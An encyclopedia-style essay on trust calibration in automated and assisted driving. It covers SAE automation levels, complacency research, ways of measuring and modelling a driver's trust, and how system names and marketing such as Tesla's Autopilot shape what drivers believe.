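# Trust Calibration in Automated and Assisted Driving

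## What calibrated trust means in a car

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and what that system can do in the situation at hand. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's ability, and under-trust is trust that falls short of it. Psychologists first developed the idea for people who supervise machines at work, such as pilots and plant operators. It now also applies to drivers whose cars steer and brake for themselves but still need a person to catch their mistakes. Over-trust can leave a driver looking at a phone while the car drifts toward a barrier. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a review of the concept by European researchers, notes that American and Dutch safety authorities have linked fatal crashes to over-trust. Under-trust usually does less harm, because the driver switches off a function that would have helped.

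### Who watches the road, and who acts when the system fails

How much trust a car deserves depends first on what its maker leaves the person to do. The usual terms come from an engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that can drive wherever a typical human could). Two questions are enough to distinguish the middle levels.

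| Level | Who must watch the road? | Who must act when the system fails? | Example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver, at all times | The driver, at once and perhaps with no warning | Mercedes-Benz MB.Drive Assist Pro |
| 3, conditional automation | The car, while the system is on | The driver, after a takeover request | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, no longer available in the new S-Class |
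| 4, driverless operation | The car | The car, by bringing itself to a safe stop | Waymo's robotaxis |

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver does everything else, including spotting hazards that the software cannot recognise. At Level 3 the driver may look away, but the car has to detect when it is about to leave its operating conditions (the roads, speeds and weather its maker designed it for) and issue a takeover request early enough for the driver to respond. SAE International expects the driver to notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension, even without a request. At Level 4 the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and need not respond to anything.

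Mercedes-Benz has products or prototypes at all three levels, and its recent choices show how unsettled Level 3 is. German regulators approved its Drive Pilot, one of the first Level 3 systems in a production car, at the end of 2021. Nevada and California followed in 2023. The driver could watch a film, and Mercedes took responsibility for any crash. But the system worked only in motorway jams, at up to 64 km/h, by day, in good weather and on mapped stretches, according to a Chinese news report from November, 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). The S-Class launched in January 2026 does not offer it. The company's technology chief plans to concentrate on advanced Level 2 systems and then go straight to Level 4, with production cars some time after 2030. Mercedes is testing S-Class robotaxi prototypes on public roads in Abu Dhabi.

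Drive Pilot's replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, covers whole trips, including turns, lane changes and traffic lights. It reached Chinese customers first. Stevens (2026) tried it in November and described it for American readers in *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*. Another review, *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026), uses the label "Level 2++", which is not an SAE International level. The plus signs refer to how much the car can do, but the driver must supervise it just as they would a car that only keeps its lane and following distance.

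The levels describe roles, which people do not always fulfill. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The level also does not measure how capable a system is. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because their operating conditions are simple, while a Level 3 car for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

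Most of the burden of calibration falls on drivers of Level 2 cars, because they decide whether the road ahead suits the system. They can only decide well with an accurate idea of what it can do. Makers must design Level 3 and Level 4 systems so that they will not engage outside their limits.

### Where the idea comes from

Bonnie Muir wrote about calibrated trust between people and machines in 1987. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) attributes to her a strict definition, in which a user's trust corresponds exactly to what the system can objectively do. This definition doesn't specify what information the user should base that trust on. In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray named three kinds: performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A driver might trust a lane-centring system because it has held the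 lane all month, because she knows that a camera finds the painted lines, or because she knows that engineers meant it for motorways. A month of good performance is, by itself, poor evidence of how the system will handle a village street with no lines.

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished ordinary use of automation, the choice to switch a system on or off, from misuse and disuse. Misuse means relying on automation when it does not merit reliance. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on their navigation system when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse means rejecting automation that would have done the job, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley saw false alarms as a common cause of disuse. A driver, for example, might silence a collision warning that sounds at every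 parked van. They used the term abuse for designers and managers automating a task without regard to the effect on the people left supervising it.

Lee and See discuss both cases in *Trust in automation*, the 2004 review that most later work on cars starts from. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They then describe three ways trust can fit a machine well or badly.

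Calibration, in the narrow sense, is how closely a driver's trust in a system matches what the system can do. A driver who believes that her car will brake for a stationary lorry at any speed, when it will do so only below 80 km/h, trusts it too much. At 120 km/h, that error could kill her.

Resolution is how precisely a driver's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a man drives two rental cars in one week. The first loses the lane markings every few minutes and the second almost never does. If he trusts the second only slightly more than the first, his resolution is poor, because the cars differ in capability much more than his trust in them does.

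Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A driver with high functional specificity trusts the car to keep its distance on the motorway but not to read a temporary speed sign. A driver with high temporal specificity becomes wary when low sun shines into the camera and relaxes when the road turns away from the sun. A driver with low temporal specificity bases trust only on the car's long-run record.

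Temporal specificity is probably the hardest of these to achieve in a car, because the situation can change every few seconds. A driver whose trust stays at the same moderate level all day could be too wary on an empty motorway and too relaxed in roadworks, and so have the wrong level of trust nearly every minute even if it is right on average.

### Trust, reliance and knowing the limits

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload, effort, time and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. A tired driver may switch on a lane-centring system he distrusts, while a driver who trusts hers completely may leave it off because she enjoys driving. Researchers therefore need to measure the two separately, using a questionnaire for trust and an eye tracker or a log of the car's controls for reliance.

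*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) distinguishes understanding of the system's limits from reported trust, the intention to hand over a task and actual use. It also adds readiness, the present capacity to take control. In Feng's example, a car nears unfamiliar roadworks and prompts its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The glance may reflect understanding or mere compliance, and the reply may express confidence in the car or a wish to be cooperative. Neither establishes that the driver could take control and steer through the roadworks.

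Correcting what drivers believe about a system may not correct what they do. A driver can recite the manual's warning that the system does not cope with roadworks and still be reading a message when roadworks appear. Another driver may know nothing about the system's limits but stay safe by always watching the road.

Mileage is also a poor guide to how well a driver understands the system. *Trust in automated vehicles* proposes counting the distinct situations in which a driver has seen the system work, rather than hours or kilometres. By that count, a commuter with 30,000 assisted kilometres on one stretch of motorway is still inexperienced. The commuter's trust may be well founded on that stretch but little more than a guess elsewhere.

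### Why rare failures are hard to catch

People come to trust automation that has a good record, and that trust can make them worse at supervising it. The classic evidence comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which used a flight simulation on a personal computer. Over four half-hour sessions, 40 people had to track a target manually, manage fuel, and supervise an automated routine that looked for malfunctions, all at once. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people, while for others its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed, an effect the researchers called complacency.

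*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version of the experiment, with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block included 16 scripted malfunctions, in which a pointer slid off centre on one of four gauges. The automation caught 14 of them (87.5 per cent) at its high setting and 9 (56.25 per cent) at its low setting. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. People whose setting varied were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the misses, while those whose setting stayed constant continued to catch them at a low rate. When the experimenters shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-setting group improved but did not catch up.

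Strictly speaking, these experiments are about the effect of constant reliability. In the 1992 version, it made no significant difference whether that constant reliability was high or low, which surprised the researchers. A machine that misses one fault in eight is also far less reliable than a driver would tolerate on a motorway. The evidence that people monitor poorly when failures are rare comes from later work. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) again used a simulated aviation display and found that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and that performance on highly reliable systems kept declining as people gained experience. People trusted the more reliable systems more, and monitored them less as their trust rose.

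Driving experience may not correct the habit of looking away, because a more reliable car gives drivers less of the feedback that would calibrate their trust. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a driver looks away at random for a tenth of the time. If the car makes a dangerous mistake every 10 km, one will happen while the driver is looking away about once every 100 km, and the driver will get a fright in the first few days. If the car makes one every 10,000 km, the expected wait is 100,000 km, which for most people is several years in which looking away has no bad consequences.

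The better car is not necessarily more dangerous, even though its driver is less likely to be watching when a failure occurs. In this example, failures have become a thousand times rarer, so even a driver who went from missing a tenth of them to missing them all would miss a hundred times fewer per kilometre.

The 1993 experiment also found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whatever the pattern of reliability. This is encouraging for Level 2 driving, where the driver in theory has nothing to do except watch. But the sessions lasted half an hour, and drivers also deal with phones, food, and children in the back seat.

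### Drivers are not pilots

Much of this research borrowed its tasks from aviation, which has safeguards that driving lacks. Airlines select their pilots, train them on the particular aircraft and retest them periodically. But a driver can collect a rental car and immediately switch on a system they have never heard of.

The two cases differ even more in the time available. The Royal Majesty's crew had a full day to notice the error. At 120 km/h, a driver who looks up two seconds late has already travelled 67 metres.

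Better training would close only part of this gap. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experimental literature, reports complacency in both experts and novices and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. Training is more likely to give pilots knowledge of the automation's limits and a rehearsed response than to make their attention steadier. Most drivers start without that knowledge or a rehearsed response.

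### What it asks of a driver, a passenger and a pedestrian

A supervising driver has to know which functions to trust and on which roads, and to revise that judgement as the road changes. At Level 2, even a perfectly calibrated driver, who correctly believes that the car will almost certainly handle the next kilometre, must keep watching in case it does not.

A robotaxi passenger does not have to supervise the car, so trust affects fewer decisions: whether to get in, whether to relax and read, and whether to request a stop. *Trust in automated vehicles* treats under-trust as the main risk at this level of automation, but a less serious one than over-trust in a car that needs supervision. That seems right for passengers, although their trust should still depend on the operator's record and on whether the car is driving in conditions it has handled before.

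The argument is much weaker for a pedestrian, who never chose the car. Feng observes that road users outside the vehicle often have no established relationship with it. The pedestrian may not be able to tell whether it is driverless, or whether the person in the front seat is paying attention. To calibrate her trust, she has to judge within a second or two whether this particular vehicle has detected her and will give way. If she steps out believing that driverless cars always brake, she risks her life, while trusting too little means a short wait at the kerb.

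## How trust is measured and modelled during a drive

A driver's trust can change several times between two junctions. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from what drivers report, how they behave, or physiological signals such as heart rate.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and physiology

Questionnaires come in two main forms. On a general scale, people rate their agreement with statements about the system as a whole, such as whether it is dependable or whether they are wary of it. On a situation-specific scale, they rate the scene they have just been through. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) used a six-item situation-specific scale, with answers from 1 to 7. Its participants started with either too much trust or too little, and this significantly affected their answers on only two of the six items, a difference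 that averaging all six would obscure.

*Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles under Distinct Driving Styles* notes that self-reports are open to subjective bias and capture trust only when someone asks. Asking more often helps little, because each question interrupts the drive.

An eye tracker or the car's own logs can record a driver's behaviour continuously. But this behaviour shows reliance rather than trust, since a driver may look down because she trusts the car or because her phone has just rung.

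Physiological signals are continuous too, and harder to fake. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) trained machine-learning models to predict trust from such signals while a simulated car either missed real hazards or warned of nonexistent ones. The best model reached an F1 score of 89.1 per cent, which penalises both wrong predictions and missed cases. But the signals are hard to interpret, because a fast heartbeat may mean that the driver distrusts the car, is working hard, or is enjoying a film.

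These measures can give very different results. In *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (Tang, Lu and You, 2026), 30 young men drove a desktop simulator manually, supervised a Level 2 system and rode in a Level 4 system. Each automated system failed to deal with a real hazard in 5 of 20 trials. At Level 2 the men spent 32 per cent of their viewing time on the instruments, compared with 7 per cent at Level 4, and they were better at telling real hazards from harmless moments. Yet they braked no faster than at Level 4 once the researchers had allowed for practice. They trusted the Level 2 system less when trust is measured by gaze, but trusted both systems about equally when it is measured by reaction time.

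Among individual men, too, larger changes in gaze between the two systems hardly correlated with larger changes in detection or reaction time (no correlation exceeded 0.14). None of these changes correlated reliably with scores on a trust questionnaire the men had completed before driving.

Some of that disagreement is probably noise. With 30 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.36 to reach statistical significance, and there were only five hazards per system. The questionnaire also recorded the men's expectations before they had any experience of the car. A more basic reason to expect disagreement is that the measures reflect things other than trust. The experimenters had told the men to monitor the Level 2 system on a tablet beside the instruments, so their gaze partly reflected that instruction. Reaction time reflects practice and alertness as well as trust. A researcher who uses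 only one of these measures may be measuring something other than trust without noticing.

### Trust has to be compared with capability

Judging whether a driver's trust is calibrated requires knowing how good the system is, as well as how much the driver trusts it. A trust score of 6 out of 7 is over-trust if the car often misses cyclists, but may be under-trust if it almost never does. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, applied this test to more than 1,000 papers and kept 96. For example, they excluded any study that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because that comparison can't show whether a rise in trust is appropriate.

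*Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (2018) points out that the driver cannot fully know which situations the system can handle, and that the car cannot observe the driver's state of mind. It proposes combining an estimate of the driver's trust with a prediction of whether the system can handle what lies ahead.

No exact reliability figure exists for a new vehicle at a particular junction, but simulator researchers can set a car's reliability by scripting its failures. In *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023), every participant met eight events, such as a deer or a construction zone. One group received eight valid takeover requests. For a second group, four of the eight requests were false alarms, and for a third, the car missed four of the events.

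Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, estimated a vehicle's reliability from the opinions of the people building it. The vehicle was a modified Renault Twizy that a Dutch research programme was developing for Level 4 operation on a university campus. Three of its engineers looked at bird's-eye drawings of nine urban scenarios and rated how reliably the finished car would behave in each, from 1 (it could not handle the scenario safely and should never encounter it) to 5 (it would cope perfectly).

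The researchers then rebuilt the nine scenarios in a simulator for 62 students and university employees who had no experience with automated vehicles. As the car approached each situation, the experimenter paused the simulation. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the car could handle it, and were never shown what the car did next.

| Scenarios | Drivers' trust (median) | Engineers' rating (median) | Result |
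|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, crosswalk, roadblock | 3 | 4 | Under-trust |
| Junction | 4 | 3 | Over-trust |
| Uphill road | 5 | 4 | Over-trust |
| Obstacle, curve, car, roundabout | 4 | 4 | No significant difference |

The most worrying result came from the junction, where a truck was crossing. Drivers described the situation as safe in 61 per cent of their explanations, often because they assumed that the sensors would detect the truck. The engineers were less sure. At the crosswalk, the engineers were fairly confident that the car would cope, but the drivers were not. An average over all nine scenarios would have hidden both errors.

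The benchmark is weak, though, because it rests on only three engineers' opinions. For the roundabout, their ratings had a median of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.7, which implies individual ratings of 1, 4 and 5. One engineer evidently thought the car should never enter a roundabout, while another thought it would manage perfectly. The drivers' median of 4 counts as well calibrated only because it matches the middle engineer's rating. The bird's-eye view may also account for some of the gap. Walker and colleagues chose it to keep feelings of risk out of the engineers' ratings, but it also showed the engineers things that were hard to see from the driver's seat.

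The participants also completed a general trust scale before and after the session. Their average score rose from 4.13 to 4.36 out of 7, although they had not seen the car handle any of the nine situations. Apparently, a few minutes of uneventful driving between the situations was enough to raise their trust.

### How trust rises and dips over one drive

Kraus and colleagues followed that kind of change more closely in two motorway simulations published in 2019. In the first, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself over a 23-mile route and overtook other vehicles seven times. After each overtake the simulation paused and the participants rated their trust from 1 to 7. Everyone had to take over at the car's request once early in the drive and once near the end. For 16 of them the car also malfunctioned halfway through. It gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the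 side of the road.

Among people whose car did not malfunction, average trust rose from 4.88 at the start to 5.72 after the seventh overtake. The early takeover briefly lowered trust across both groups, from about 5.5 to 5.3, but it was back at 5.5 after the next overtake. The malfunction lowered trust more, from 5.69 to 5.06, but it recovered to 5.74 after one trouble-free overtake. By the seventh overtake, trust did not differ significantly between the two groups.

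The late takeover did not fit this pattern, because trust fell in both groups and did not recover. In the group without a malfunction, it fell from 5.72 to 5.12, then to 5.02 after the car resumed control. The experiment ended there, so it is unclear whether repeated takeovers do lasting damage to trust or whether it just needed longer to recover.

The second experiment, with 47 people, left out the takeovers and varied what participants knew about malfunctions. Half learned beforehand that glare from large reflective surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and they experienced a malfunction during practice. When the car malfunctioned in the main drive, trust barely changed among the informed participants (5.75 to 5.67), but among the uninformed it fell from 5.60 to 5.13 and then recovered. This suggests that a failure reduces trust less when people expect it. But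 the groups had only 11 and 12 members, and the researchers tested each for a drop separately. They found a significant drop in only one group, which is weak evidence that the groups differed.

I doubt that the data show the quick recovery in trust to be successful calibration. Owners would not accept a real car that stopped at the roadside once every 23 miles, although this one stopped safely and put nobody in danger. Whether 5.74 was too much trust depends on how often the system would fail and how badly, which the participants could not learn from one drive.

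### A model of trust from one event to the next

A dynamic model turns such ups and downs into a rule for calculating a driver's trust from its previous level and from what has just happened. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues published one in 2021 for a simulated Level 3 car that asks its driver to steer around obstacles. It updates trust at every event:

T(k+1) = a·T(k) + b₁·L(k) + b₂·F(k) + b₃·M(k) + u(k)

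- k is the number of the event, counting from the start of the drive.
- T(k) is the driver's trust at event k, on a scale from 0 to 100, and T(k+1) is trust at the next event.
- L(k) is 1 if the car correctly warned of an obstacle, and 0 otherwise.
- F(k) is 1 if the car gave a false alarm, and 0 otherwise.
- M(k) is 1 if the car missed a real obstacle, and 0 otherwise.
- a is the share of existing trust that carries over to the next event.
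- b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the amounts that a correct warning, a false alarm and a miss contribute.
- u(k) is random variation that the model does not explain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.9, b₁ is 9, b₂ is 4 and b₃ is 1, and ignore the random term. A driver whose trust is 60 moves to 0.9 × 60 + 9 = 63 after a correct warning, to 58 after a false alarm and to 55 after a miss. If a miss follows the correct warning, her trust falls from 63 to 57.7. Two more correct warnings bring it to 63.8, slightly above its level before the miss. In this example, a miss also lowers trust more when the driver's trust is higher, by 7.5 points from 85 compared with 5 points from 60.

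The car cannot measure T directly, so the model links it to three things the car can record between events: the share of time the driver looks at a secondary task, the share of time she has the automation switched on, and her rate of scoring on the secondary task. In the model, each equals trust multiplied by a constant, plus random error. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, combines the equation's prediction of trust with these observations. Suppose the equation predicts 57.7 after the miss, but the driver looks at her secondary task as much as a person with trust of 70 would. If the filter gives the observation a weight of one quarter, the estimate becomes 57.7 + 0.25 × (70 − 57.7), or about 60.8.

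To fit the constants, the researchers had 80 people search for the letter Q among Os while the simulated car drove. Each person made two drives with 12 events apiece and reported after the events whether their trust had gone up or down. Data from 76 people were used to fit the model, and data from the other four to test it. The typical error was below 10 points out of 100 for one of the four and below 20 for the other three. The model can therefore distinguish a very trusting driver from a very wary one, but it is too coarse to follow single events, because the researchers counted even a "significant" reported change as only 6 points.

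The measures conflicted for one of the four test drivers. After a false alarm, the driver reported less trust but then used the automation more and looked at the secondary task more, so the estimate of trust went up.

People's reactions to the same event vary more than a model with fixed constants allows. In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019), 25.2 per cent of false alarms lowered trust and 18.5 per cent raised it. The direction of the average effect can also differ between experiments. Correct requests to take over mostly raised trust in the Azevedo-Sa study, whereas takeovers lowered it in Kraus's. Perhaps participants saw the request as a sign of competence when there was an abandoned vehicle in the lane, but as a sign of a limitation when it came on an ordinary stretch of motorway.

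The filter is also difficult to use in practice because it requires data on when the car has missed an obstacle, which the car cannot detect at the time. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues suggest that the car could detect its errors as it gets closer to the obstacle, or that drivers could report them.

### From trust to reliance

A trust estimate does not by itself predict whether the driver will switch the automation off. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, added that step. Their model tracks trust, perceived risk and mental workload separately, second by second. Each has an equation of the same form, which for trust is:

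T(k+1) = a·T(k) + b·d(k) + c

k counts seconds, trust runs from 0 to 1, and d(k) is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The constant a again sets how much trust carries over, b is the effect of the construction zone, and c is a steady drift. Each driver has personal thresholds for trust, perceived risk and workload. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust is above its threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold. Two drivers with the same trust level, such as 0.6, can therefore differ in whether they use the automation.

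The researchers fitted the model to each of 16 people separately. It matched more than 80 per cent of the on-or-off choices for 13 of them, but two of the perfect scores were for people for whom it predicted no switching at all. As a harder test, they refitted the model to the first half of the drive for seven people it had described well, then used it to predict the second half. Accuracy exceeded 80 per cent for four people and fell to about 40 per cent or less for two.

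In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) tested their later version with 20 people. It calculates a range of possible values instead of a single best estimate. It updates the range every second according to whether the automation is on or off, and again whenever the driver answers a question about trust, risk or workload at a stop. This method doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve, which is hard to justify with a few minutes of data per driver. However, the car must still ask questions, whereas the 2021 estimator, once fitted, needs only an eye tracker and the car's own records.

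The range-based version predicted reliance 60 seconds ahead with an average score of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A conventional probabilistic filter scored 0.76, and the model without updates during the test scored 0.68. For predictions 15 seconds ahead, the advantage over the conventional filter was negligible (0.74 against 0.72). Results varied widely between drivers. For some, the range was narrow and consistent with all their later answers, while for others it was consistent only because it covered more than a third of the possible values.

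These models can predict fairly well whether some drivers will be using the automation a minute from now, if those drivers keep behaving as they did a few minutes earlier. The automation in both of Jeevanandam and Jain's experiments never made a mistake, so they did not test reliance after a failure. The 2026 analysis also left out three people who did not switch the automation on or off during the fitting period, and two who crashed. Drivers who never intervene are both worrying and hard to model because their behaviour gives no sign of where their threshold lies.

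All three models are based on simulator studies, where people may feel less at risk than on a road. The data come mostly from young adults on drives of well under an hour, and none of the studies followed drivers over the weeks in which habits form. Jeevanandam and Jain have not yet connected their estimator to a car that changes its displays or warnings in response. Field evidence is also scarce beyond these models. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 studies of trust calibration and found no field experiments among them.

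## What drivers are told: names, advertising and instruction

Drivers form expectations of a system before they first use it. Its name, its advertising and the salesperson's account all help set their initial trust, which experience then changes. In the event-by-event model described earlier, with its invented carry-over of 0.9, a 20-point gap in initial trust between two drivers would shrink to about 7 points after ten events that affected both alike. But on an empty motorway, a driver may go weeks without an event that tests what she has heard.

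### What people infer from a name

The cleanest evidence about names comes from a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Teoh (2020) analysed it in *What's in a name?* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a road-safety research group. Interviewers gave each driver two names, chosen at random from those of five Level 2 systems then on sale, and asked which activities would be safe while each system was running. They did not mention the makers or describe what the systems did.

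IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that people asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its driver assistance system, were the most likely to think each activity was safe. Of these, 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, and 6 per cent thought it would be safe to nap. For the other names, the figures were at most 33 per cent and 3 per cent.

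Because each driver heard randomly chosen names, the differences can't be due to the kind of person who buys a Tesla. But people may have answered partly from what they already knew. Tesla had used the name Autopilot since 2014, and fatal crashes had put it in the news. The answers are also opinions about an imaginary drive, mostly from people who had never used such a system.

One result points towards under-trust. InsideEVs' *IIHS* reports that only 27 per cent thought hands-free driving would be safe with Cadillac's Super Cruise, the one system of the five that its maker had designed for hands-free use. People had learned little from the name about what the car could do.

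Plainer technical terms may not solve the problem. *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation* surveyed an online sample of drivers about who is responsible for driving under each of 13 terms. They rated steering, speed control and monitoring separately, from 1 (the human is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is). In several cases the ratings did not match the terms' technical definitions.

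### One car under two names

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, studied the question on a real road. They recruited 90 people who had never driven a Level 2 car and introduced them all to a 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise and its badges covered. Half of the participants learned about the system as "AutonoDrive" and half as "DriveAssist". Some read a booklet, some watched a video, and others rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system.

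Both versions contained the same safety information and nothing false, but they differed in emphasis. The AutonoDrive booklet had a photograph of a smiling driver with hands behind the head, while the DriveAssist booklet showed the driver's hands near the wheel. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until he reached the limitations, which he read quickly and flatly. The AutonoDrive demonstrator raised his hands dramatically from the wheel and vouched for the system's reliability.

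Of the 90 participants, 88 correctly answered that drivers could take their hands and feet off the controls but had to watch the road. Before driving, however, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the other participants that the system would avoid a collision in each of the eight hazards on the questionnaire, including a deer walking towards the lane and a car moving over from the next lane. The system was unlikely to cope with most of these hazards.

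The participants then drove about 31 miles on a motorway near Washington, with a researcher in the passenger seat.

| Measured during or after the drive | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Both hands away from the wheel (share of time) | 88% | 77% |
| Feet away from the pedals (share of time) | 70% | 54% |
| Knew that the system does not respond to vehicles beside it | 44% | 84% |
| Knew that it does not respond to vehicles behind it | 69% | 89% |
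| Thought the name overstated the system's ability | 42% | 11% |

Driving with hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals shows confidence in Super Cruise but isn't misuse, since the system allows both. The mistaken beliefs are more worrying. More than half of the AutonoDrive group thought the system responded to vehicles alongside, even though they had been told it did not. A driver who believes that has less reason to watch the next lane.

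Evidence about emergencies is weaker. At the edge of its mapped area, the system handed steering back to the driver without warning, and 23 per cent of the AutonoDrive group took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel, compared with 6 per cent of the DriveAssist group. But the researchers had set four seconds in advance as the limit for an acceptable response, and the groups did not differ significantly on that measure. The researchers also told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened the longest response times.

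Half an hour of driving did not correct the errors, and made some worse. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected the car to slow for a tight curve rose from 27 to 62 per cent. Singer and Jenness suspect that a pleasant drive improved people's opinion of the system in general, including abilities they had never seen it use.

They contrast this with a 2013 simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, in which 51 people read different descriptions of adaptive cruise control. Those whose description left out the system's problems began with high trust, lost it over three drives, and finished with less trust than any other group. The results probably differ because the simulator drives let people find out that they were wrong.

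Singer and Jenness changed the name, pictures, wording and tone together, so their experiment cannot isolate the effect of the name "AutonoDrive". They suggest that a name may still influence people who recognise it as misleading, because the AutonoDrive group overestimated the car's abilities even though 42 per cent of its members thought the name exaggerated them. This follows only if the members who thought the name was exaggerated also overestimated the car.

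### Can an introduction cause a collision?

In "Introduction matters" (2018), Moritz Körber, Eva Baseler and Klaus Bengler introduced 40 people to a simulated Level 3 car. Half received an introduction meant to promote trust, and half received one meant to lower it. The researchers measured where people looked and how they took over from the car.

The differences were small, according to FAAC's *Driver Research*, an account by a simulator company. The trust-lowering video had one extra scene, in which a driver takes over in a non-critical situation. The text that came with it described a takeover as possible at any time, while the other group's text described it as possible but unlikely. Each person also took a practice drive of about two minutes, in which the trust-lowered group had to take over at short notice to avoid a broken-down vehicle and the trust-promoted group took over on an empty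 road.

Everyone then spent 17 minutes on a simulated motorway with a secondary task. The trust-promoted group looked more at the task and less at the road and instruments. When an obstacle required them to take over, they needed 1.15 seconds longer on average to do so, and their minimum time to collision was 0.93 seconds shorter. Six of them hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. If the introductions had made no difference, the chance of all six collisions falling in the same group of 20 would be about one in fifty.

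The introductions probably mattered, but not necessarily because they changed trust. One group had just rehearsed an emergency takeover around a stopped vehicle before facing another obstacle, so practice could explain much of their advantage. The link between trust and gaze is better supported, because people who reported more trust also looked at the road less. Looking away is permitted at Level 3 and becomes dangerous only if the driver then responds too late.

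Accounts of the study disagree about which group took control more often in the two situations where doing so was optional. According to the published abstract, the trust-promoted group had 3.65 to 5 times higher odds of taking control. But Realtime Technologies' *Human Factors Research* (2019) reports that the trust-lowered group did so 2.5 times more often, and Singer and Jenness also describe the trust-promoted group as less likely to intervene. This second version fits the study's other results, so the groups are probably reversed in the abstract.

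### Why comparing brands cannot isolate the name

Owners have seen more of a system's name and advertising than any volunteer has. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of partial automation, roughly 200 for each of three brands. Of the Super Cruise users, 53 per cent said they were comfortable treating their vehicle as fully self-driving, compared with 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of those using Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

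Something other than the name must have made Cadillac's owners so comfortable, because respondents to the telephone survey were less confident about driving hands-off with Super Cruise than with ProPILOT Assist. The order here is therefore not a ranking of names, with "Assist" as the safe choice.

Many factors could explain the difference. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, while Tesla's and Nissan's systems do not. Its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. The three systems also differ in how they get a driver to pay attention again and in what happens if the driver steers. Most of the Cadillac and Tesla owners were men, while Nissan's were about evenly divided between men and women. Most Cadillac owners were over 50, and a quarter of Tesla's were under 35. Buyers also choose their cars, so someone who already wants a car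 that drives itself may pick the brand that seems to offer one.

A larger survey of the same brands could not separate the effect of a system's name from the effect of the car, because each system has only one name. That would require randomly assigning drivers to different names for the same car, and even Singer and Jenness changed more than the name. The survey does show that many experienced users were comfortable with a false description of their car.

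### The California case

EVMagz reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, opened an investigation into Tesla's marketing in 2021. From May of that year, Tesla's website used the labels "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although the cars on sale could not drive without supervision.

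The DMV says its accusations against Tesla's two licences date from November 2023. Tesla later replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found that both original terms were misleading and broke state law. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days.

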